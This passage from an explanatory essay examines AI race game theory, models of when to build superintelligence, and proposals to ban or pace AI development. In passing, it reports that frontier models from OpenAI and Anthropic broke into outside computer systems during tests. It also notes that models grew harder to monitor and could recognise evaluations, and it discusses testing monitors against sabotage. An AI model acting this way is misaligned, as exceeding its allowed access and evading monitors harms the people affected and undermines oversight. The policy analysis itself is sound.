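Katzke and Futerman reach the lower figure by accepting a premise held by supporters of racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival has a reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. The advantage would also have to come from a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden jump leaves the least time to adapt methods of control. The few people in charge of the system would also have the same advantage over their fellow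 citizens. Katzke and Futerman argue only that the reasons for racing also make winning dangerous, and they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, neither side needs much trust in the other to stop. If the United States thinks China will stop with probability *r*, stopping is worth 10*r* and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*). Stopping is better when *r* is greater than 1/9, so 12% confidence is enough. But they chose these numbers to illustrate the game. If racing alone were worth 8 and racing together 4, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but each side would need to be at least 67% confident that the other would stop.

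They also give an example in which a state builds despite the danger. The United States is about to finish a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers just as bad. It therefore builds, accepting a 10% risk to everyone's survival. A treaty that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would change its decision.

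Katzke and Futerman think such a treaty is easier to check than most. Arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying also see military secrets. But a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can spot, and a state could keep them apart from its military computers. The treaty would be harder to check if developers learned to train such a system across many small sites.

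*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint co-written by Aguirre, calculates how bad losing control must be before a state prefers to pause. In the model, two states each choose either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause and make their system completely safe. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both sides.

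Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82%, but its win may be a catastrophe, so racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

This falls below 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6. So if losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, neither state gains by breaking a joint pause. Below that threshold, the states race. A state should pause even while its rival races only if *C* is above about 8.9. Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma.

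A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, a joint pause is stable once *C* reaches about 0.8. A lead makes a joint pause harder in one way, because the state behind may try to overtake a leader that has paused. If one state would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, it should pause even on its own once *C* passes 1.4, but the state behind keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6.

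Most people would say that human extinction is far more than 1.6 times as bad as winning a race is good, so these thresholds look easy to meet. But they depend on the model's assumption that a pause always works, in that one state still ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence even if both pause. They also depend on a 15% risk, which the authors estimated from expert surveys whose answers vary widely. With a 50% risk, equal states would stick to a joint pause at almost any value of *C*, but neither would pause alone until *C* passed 70, because the model gives a state that takes bigger risks a bigger gain in speed.

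Governments act on how dangerous they believe losing control of AI would be. Roussel and colleagues think belief in the danger is growing, and cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of their evidence is from before 2025. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the US administration has since cited foreign competition as a reason not to regulate AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

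### Disagreement, cheating and the use of a lead

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race carries two old dangers, being overtaken and starting a war, and a new one, losing control to the AI. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they note that the United States has allowed sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies with an interest in it. If Rendall and colleagues are right, Americans are overestimating *q*, and could raise its true value by acting on that mistake.

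States may also disagree about the risk. Suppose the United States believes that winning alone is worth 2, while China expects to control whatever it builds and values winning alone at 12. China will then race regardless of what the United States does, and the United States, knowing this, will race too. A trust dilemma requires both sides to be afraid, so one confident government is enough to start a race, even if its confidence is misplaced.

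The more builders there are, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly decide it is safe to go ahead. If ten builders judge the risk independently and each has a 10% chance of making this mistake, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious builder decides for everyone.

The more a country could gain by racing in secret, the more reliable detection must be to deter it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that secretly races gets 12 if nobody notices. If the other side notices in time, both race and the cheater gets 1. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 18%. If a secret win were worth 100, inspectors would need to catch more than 90% of attempts. They would also have to catch them before a superintelligence exists, because finding out afterwards would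 be useless. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so a long ban may become harder to enforce every year.

Another objection is that getting ahead can make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead the United States could use some of it for extra alignment work at the critical moment. Armstrong and colleagues' model offers some support, since a leader whose rivals know its position can take more precautions as its lead grows. But the leader has to be willing to give up part of its lead, and trying to get ahead may make its rivals speed up. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking the project and accepting the safety rules the winner offers.

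In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what the winner would do next. If the United States got AGI a year before China, and China responded with an emergency programme, the United States could try to sabotage the programme by hacking it, bomb it, share the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth before China caught up. Gwern wants supporters of a race to say which of these they would choose and why a government would really do it. He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects.

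Spending the year on safety only partly answers Gwern, because a leader that succeeds still has to stop its rivals from building a dangerous system or teach them how to build a safe one. Teaching them could backfire. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish builders can be expected to accept more risk than is good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not reduce the danger. Suppose a builder will accept a 20% risk but holds back because it currently faces 30%. If it learns a technique that lowers the risk to 18%, it goes ahead, and everyone else faces a risk that they did not face before.

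### When to stop waiting

Now suppose that the whole world could agree on when to build. It would still have to decide how long to wait. Let *V* be the value of a superintelligence that people control, *c* the cost of a year's delay, *r*₀ the chance of catastrophe if people build now, and *r*₁ the chance if they build in a year. Count a catastrophe as 0. Building now is worth (1 − *r*₀) × *V*, and waiting a year is worth (1 − *r*₁) × *V* − *c*. Waiting is better if

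(*r*₀ − *r*₁) × *V* > *c*.

People should therefore wait another year as long as the fall in risk, multiplied by the value at stake (*V*), is greater than the loss from the delay (*c*). If *V* is 100 and *c* is 1, they should wait if the year would lower the risk from 30% to 27%, which is worth 3, but build if it would lower the risk only to 29.5%, which is worth 0.5.

If the risk kept falling by a tenth of its level each year, the yearly gain would shrink from 3 points to 2.7, then 2.4. The gain would drop below 1 point after eleven years, when the risk was about 9%, so the rule does not require waiting until the risk is zero.

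Looking only one year ahead can also mislead people if progress comes in bursts. Suppose each year of delay does as much harm as one percentage point of risk. Suppose also that researchers learn nothing useful for five years and then make a discovery that cuts the risk from 30% to 10%. People looking one year ahead would build at once, but people looking six years ahead would see that waiting cuts the risk by 20 points and does harm equal to 6. Alignment research may well be like this, so a year without progress is a weak reason to stop waiting.

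If control is impossible in principle, *r* never falls, and each year of waiting is a loss with no offsetting gain. People should then either build now or never build. With *r* staying at 99%, building is worth 1 and not building is worth 50, so never building is the better choice.

But few people can be sure that *r* is stuck, and finding out may require waiting. If a decade of well-funded research failed to improve control, that would be a good reason to think *r* is stuck. A test could also show that a particular system is safer or more dangerous than people thought, even if the test did not improve it. In that case, it is better to build when the test results look good enough than on a date set in advance.

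### Whose lives the timing models count

The harm from delay depends on whose lives count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes that superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, roughly what they could expect if they kept a healthy 20-year-old's risk of dying. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises their life expectancy when

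(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Nearly all of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average to only 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these waiting times:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 99% |
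|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build now | Build now | Build now | Never |
| 1% | Build now | Build now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The reductions are relative, so 10% means a risk of 50% falls to 45% in the first year. With no progress, the best choice is either to build now or never to build. The longest waits come when progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. If people care 3% less about each successive year, they should be more cautious. With no progress, they should never build at a starting risk of 50% or more. At a starting risk of 20% with 10% progress, they should wait 2.6 years instead of eight months.

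Even Bostrom's figures justify a pause of several years for somebody who thinks the risk is high and research is making progress. His paper is a much better argument against an indefinite ban than against a temporary one. He also notes that the best launch date differs between people, because the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people can wait longer.

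Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation, and including them could reverse the result. In the rule for waiting, the deaths of people alive today make up most of *c*, but a catastrophe would also prevent every later generation from existing. If counting them raised *V* from 100 to 10,000 and left *c* at 1, another year of waiting would be justified if it lowered the risk by one hundredth of a percentage point. Bostrom notes that in his 2003 work, which did count future people, even very long delays could be worthwhile. Many people care what happens to their grandchildren without having any theory about future generations, and they too might want to wait longer than he suggests.

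In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds Bostrom's push for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more impatient than most.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers how long people should keep using AI that makes them richer but might kill them. He imagines a planner who tries to maximise everyone's wellbeing. The AI speeds up economic growth and carries the same risk of extinction each year it runs. Bostrom lists this among the models that take an impersonal view, counting future people as well as those alive now.

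The planner's decision depends heavily on how much extra income benefits people who are already rich. A lecture summary by Markus' Academy (2023) describes a version with logarithmic utility, so a 10% rise in income adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich people are. Suppose AI raises income by 10% a year, this adds 0.1 to wellbeing, wellbeing today is 6, and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%. In the first year, running the AI adds 0.1 and carries an expected loss of 1% of 6, or 0.06, so the planner runs it. The expected loss grows as people get richer. After 40 years wellbeing reaches 10, the expected loss equals the gain, and the planner stops, having accepted a total extinction risk of about 33%.

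Now suppose that a 10% rise in income does only half as much good once income has doubled. With the other numbers unchanged, this modest change in the value of money makes the planner stop after four or five years, and the total risk to everyone's life falls from one in three to about 4%. Jones's planner accepts much more risk if AI also helps people live longer, because extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra money does. That brings Jones's conclusion closer to Bostrom's, though the two count different people.

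The yearly risk in Jones's basic model is constant, so a pause cannot reduce it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to let safety improve during a pause. Houlden later found an error in the code behind his table of the best pauses. In the corrected table, pausing is best in some cases where it wasn't in the original, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact output of any of these models.

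### Whether a pause would make AI safer

All the arguments for a temporary pause depend on safety research continuing to make progress during it. Bostrom is sceptical about how much researchers can do before they have the system they are worried about. They can study weaker models and develop theories, but they do not know what design that system will have. Once it exists, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before releasing it. In some of his scenarios, speeding up AI development is worthwhile because the period of very rapid safety progress then begins sooner.

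The experience of AI companies partly supports him. OpenAI had to build Astra to find out that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. But a ban on more capable systems would leave the existing ones available to study. Researchers could keep learning from today's frontier models for years, since even the companies that built them do not fully understand why those models attacked other people's computers. Researchers could also keep developing training methods on small models, as Chen and colleagues did, and work on formal verification does not need a frontier model.

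Research could probably continue for some time without more capable systems, but it is much less clear how far the results would apply to a superintelligence. If researchers had learned all they usefully could from current models after five years, waiting another five might achieve little unless they could build something slightly more capable to study. A ban that allowed small, closely supervised steps would avoid this problem, but each step would bring some of the risk the ban was meant to prevent.

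Another weakness of Bostrom's plan is that a pause before release protects the public only if the system is harmless while its builder studies it. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models all happened during tests. A superintelligence could cause a catastrophe during the months that Bostrom sets aside for making it safe. The builder would also find it hardest to hold back then, because it would have a finished system and rivals might be close behind.

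What people do during a pause matters as much as its length. Companies could move their engineers and computers to safety research, or they could stockpile chips and improve their algorithms, so that capability jumps as soon as the pause ends and safety researchers have less time to react. Suppose the risk starts at 30% and a two-year delay does as much harm as adding 2 percentage points of risk. If the companies use the time for safety work and the risk falls to 24%, the 6-point reduction outweighs the harm of the delay, so the pause is worthwhile. If they spend it preparing for the next race and the risk stays at 30%, the pause does more harm than good.

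## What proposals to wait would accept as proof of control

A pause can end on a fixed date or when people have learned to control the technology they feared. The second kind needs a test of control and someone to judge the result. Current proposals to stop or slow AI development differ on the test and the judge, and some don't name a judge.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to ban superintelligence permanently. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban that could end under two conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a treaty that would implement such a ban. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a series of limits on capability. Amodei wants a law that slows companies down.

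| Proposal | What stops | What would lift the stop | Who decides | If the evidence never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI for a time | Nothing for superintelligence, federal rules for the rest | Congress | The ban stays |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public support | Not stated | The ban stays |
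| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Solutions to the critical problems of alignment | Presumably a council led by the United States and China | The halt continues, perhaps for decades |
| OpenAI's limits | Progress beyond an agreed level of capability | Sufficient safeguards, beginning with better monitoring | Not stated | Developers stay below the limit |
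| Amodei's law | Models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities | Matching improvements in safeguards | Government, with help from outside testers | Government can keep blocking the model |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | The passage of 60 to 90 days | A government agency, which can extend it | It ends anyway, unless the agency extends it |

### A permanent ban

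Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until the country has comprehensive federal regulations.

No evidence could end the permanent ban. The pause would end once the regulations existed, even if they didn't require anyone to demonstrate control, so a lot would depend on what Congress put in them.

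Casar describes the aim as banning "AI too powerful for humans to control." Taken literally, that is narrower than the bill's ban, which would still forbid a superintelligence that people had found a way to control. The two bans are the same only if controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

A supporter could answer that a later Congress can repeal any law, so even a permanent ban would end if the evidence were good enough. They could also say that control isn't the only worry, since someone who fears an AI-assisted coup has reason to forbid a superintelligence that obeys its owner perfectly.

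Casar was still promoting the bill on 30 November. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when a new Congress convenes, as it will in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

### A ban that evidence could lift

The Statement on Superintelligence, which had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead.

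Because of the second condition, proof of control wouldn't be enough. People could accept that a superintelligence was controllable and still refuse it because they expected to lose their jobs or freedom. The Future of Life Institute lists both losses among its concerns.

The scientific condition is hard to meet however one counts the experts, because the consensus has to come before development. Scientists would have to agree about a system that nobody has built, judging it by its design and by test results from weaker systems. They don't yet know how far such results apply to stronger ones.

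Scher and colleagues at MIRI have worked out in detail what a ban would stop. They measure a training run by its floating-point operations, the arithmetic operations a computer does while training a model. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could do smaller ones.

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed maximum. People could keep using it, but nobody could train a new model with that much computation.

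To enforce the limits, governments would track advanced chips from the factory onwards and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. If each chip managed 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 16 hidden chips would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴. Anyone training a large model in secret would therefore have to hide far more than 16 chips.

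Better algorithms could undermine this limit. If they made training ten times as efficient, a legal run would produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁵ operations today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to police than a warehouse of chips. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would work if governments adopted it now, but they warn that progress in AI could make it less effective.

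The halt would last "for as long as is necessary to solve critical alignment challenges". Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from chips and electricity, but they have no comparable way to measure how much of the alignment problem researchers have solved. An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, so both would presumably have to agree before anyone resumed. A country that had fallen behind might reject good evidence to keep its rival waiting, or both countries might accept poor evidence because they were eager to resume.

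### OpenAI's limits relative to people

OpenAI published its proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. The proposal would set limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. OpenAI's reason is the one Aguirre gives for worrying about aligned systems, that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.

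Altman doubted in 2015 that anyone could stop AI, but he now writes that limits are "not a natural position for me to be excited about, but I am" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). His company says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future, and it asks every other frontier laboratory to promise the same. The company thereby accepts the central claim of the argument for waiting. But it is hard to hold a laboratory to that promise until someone defines what giving up control would look like.

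OpenAI's other principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold in a series. It wants the first test to focus on monitorability, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had similarly suggested on 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that developers agree not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

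This test addresses a weakness that OpenAI has found in its own models, and a company could fail it. For example, testers could train a model to sabotage its work and count how often the monitor caught the sabotage. They would still have to agree on a pass mark, and the model they trained would have to be as good at hiding sabotage as the next generation of models.

Passing wouldn't prove control, though. Monitoring mainly helps with comprehension, only one of Aguirre's five requirements for meaningful human control. OpenAI's staff noticed early signs of the Hugging Face attack but didn't prevent it.

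OpenAI was more specific about enforcement three years ago. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast capability grows each year. It also said the world would probably need an international authority, like the one for nuclear sites, to inspect the largest projects. The new proposal is better on what to measure, but it doesn't say who would stop a company that crossed the line.

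### Perplexity

To set the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads part of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*.

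Better models have lower perplexity. Suppose a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Its log-perplexity is 0.92, and its perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

Pachocki thinks this one number has tracked the arrival of new abilities surprisingly well. His figures come from OpenAI's internal code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

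| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, which he expects but can't name |

The last row is a forecast, not a proposed limit. OpenAI hasn't suggested a number at which developers should stop.

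The most serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of what models can do comes from later training, and reasoning step by step doesn't lower the score. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though almost three years of progress separate them. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that time. Developers who reached a limit could also keep improving their models in ways the limit doesn't measure.

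Scores from different companies are hard to compare, because companies test on different texts and split them into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided both problems when it tested its MAI-2 Base model, with OpenAI's permission, on OpenAI's text split into the same tokens. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But unlike on most tests, a company trying to avoid a limit would want a worse score. It could get one by keeping code like the test text out of pretraining and teaching the model to program later.

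Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. It can't be zero, because some text is unpredictable even to the cleverest reader. A model that goes from 0.76 to 0.68 has covered half the distance to the floor if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller drops in the score will mean larger gains in intelligence, which would make it hard to decide how far apart to set the thresholds. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may result from how OpenAI took the measurements, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

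Perplexity is still useful as a warning. If it dropped suddenly, people would know that a company had built a much stronger model before anyone had worked out what the model could do. But perplexity doesn't measure whether the company can control the model.

### Safety cases

Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to attack one another's safety cases before they first use their most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

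For the hospital's scheduling system, the main claim might be that it won't seriously harm a patient in the next year. Several smaller claims would support this: the system can't send anything outside the hospital's network, a separate program blocks any list with a missing name, and the staff can return to manual scheduling within ten minutes. Each would need its own evidence, such as a record of drills. Outsiders would then look for weaknesses, and might find that the staff had only practised on quiet days, or that nothing prevents the system from moving cancer patients to the bottom of the list.

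A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case approval is bound to fail at present, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear "safety-washing", Common Dreams reports, in which companies carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval." Engineers who write safety cases for oil platforms know how steel and gas behave, but nobody understands advanced AI that well, and much of the evidence would come from tests that the models can recognise.

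Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the group prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can check a cap without understanding the model. But a cap can only slow development, and eventually somebody must decide whether to raise it, which would require something very like a safety case. For now, safety cases may be more useful for stopping a project than for approving one, because finding a flaw in the argument is a much better reason to stop than failing to find one is to go ahead.

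### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 people signed it. The letter asks the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but it does not yet ask for a slowdown.

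Amodei went further in September. He wanted companies to let in outside evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate limits on progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He thinks today's models are an almost endless source of insight.

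His November essay proposes a law with five elements:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks every time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would get roughly the access that employees have, so that they could check whether safety practices work as described.
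- **A speed limit.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models.
- **Pacing.** The law would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The fifth element comes closest to requiring proof of control, while the speed limit requires only time. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta reports that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a reactor. People could study the new model during the wait, but they might find nothing and have to let it proceed. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into outside systems in January, and a 90-day wait would have ended long before then.

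Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, the waiting period alone would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, and the thresholds in his law would have to provide the rest.

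### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic is trying a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. It has also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

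Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic continued it, since it applies to each new model. He expects it to delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of most white-collar work by about four weeks.

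In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. He calculates that if Anthropic needs six more generations to reach a system it can't stop, the waits will add up to 84 days. By the same calculation, the waits that Amodei wants Congress to impose would total 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should accept any delay it can get, whatever its rivals do.

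Outsiders also have few ways to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to resume. Tech Trenches still believes the schedule did change, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm future delays, but Mowshowitz says that companies haven't kept their promise to give them full access.

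Anthropic used to have a firmer commitment, a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's rules for handling more dangerous models) to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead.

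OpenAI's 2025 safety framework has a similar exception. The company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Under rules like these, whether a company waits depends partly on its least careful rival, even when the evidence about its own model hasn't changed. The November delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes do more than its rules require, but nobody can rely on it to do so.

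### Objections to waiting

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he argues for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up. His refusal affects what can become law, because Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. In response, Amodei proposes letting the states go further than Congress. He also considers voluntary promises insufficient because, he argues, one company that breaks its word could endanger the public.

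Companies can't easily agree among themselves to wait, either. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American antitrust law might treat a joint slowdown by competitors as a conspiracy to restrict output. Companies would probably need the government's help even if they all wanted to stop.

The risk of China catching up is a stronger objection to a long wait than to a short one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. They save effort by learning from American models and copying methods that have already worked, and they would lose some of that help if the Americans slowed down. ChinaTalk therefore argues that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead.

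That helps Amodei, who wants to gain months or perhaps a year or two, but not anyone who wants to wait for proof. Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up about six months into an American pause, and think even a joint American and Chinese pause might gain only a couple of years unless other countries joined. Lifland thinks safety requires many years, so he wants the United States to pause at once and try hard for a deal with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind, which means going ahead without proof if the alternative were a Chinese superintelligence. Beijing's first reaction wasn't promising, with the state newspaper *Global Times* describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

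Another complaint is that the rules would protect the leading companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, who argues that only large companies can afford the lawyers and that they would end up writing the rules. He also asks who will supervise the regulators. Anthropic's June framework would partly address the concern about small companies by exempting small start-ups. It would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would forbid anyone from training at a tenth of that scale.

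Le Pogam's suspicion about who writes the rules is harder to dismiss. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the one federal bill Anthropic has supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe were imminent. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes a reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino says the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. He says it was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Bullock suggests writing the stronger bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it, which seems a fair test.

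Campaigners for a ban object that pacing development does not reduce the danger. Sanders says that when you are racing towards a cliff, "You hit the brakes." Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Amodei's rules would still let the industry get dangerously close to AI that improves itself without human involvement. The campaigners are right that a waiting period includes no test of control. Their objection is less fair to Amodei's fifth principle, which could stop a company indefinitely if the thresholds were strict and the government enforced them, though nobody can tell how strict the principle is without the thresholds.

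Those who want a global pause also disagree about whether one company or country should stop first. The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause, but opposes asking companies to stop regardless of what others do. He thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that the world will then need companies that take alignment seriously to still be developing AI. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Alexander's position makes sense only if careful companies would have a real chance of keeping control of the AI they build, because otherwise their continued work achieves very little.

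### The moratorium of 1974

Scientists have stopped their own research over safety before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* called *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Researchers had recently learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Berg and his colleagues asked them to put off some experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals, until people understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the organisms from spreading.

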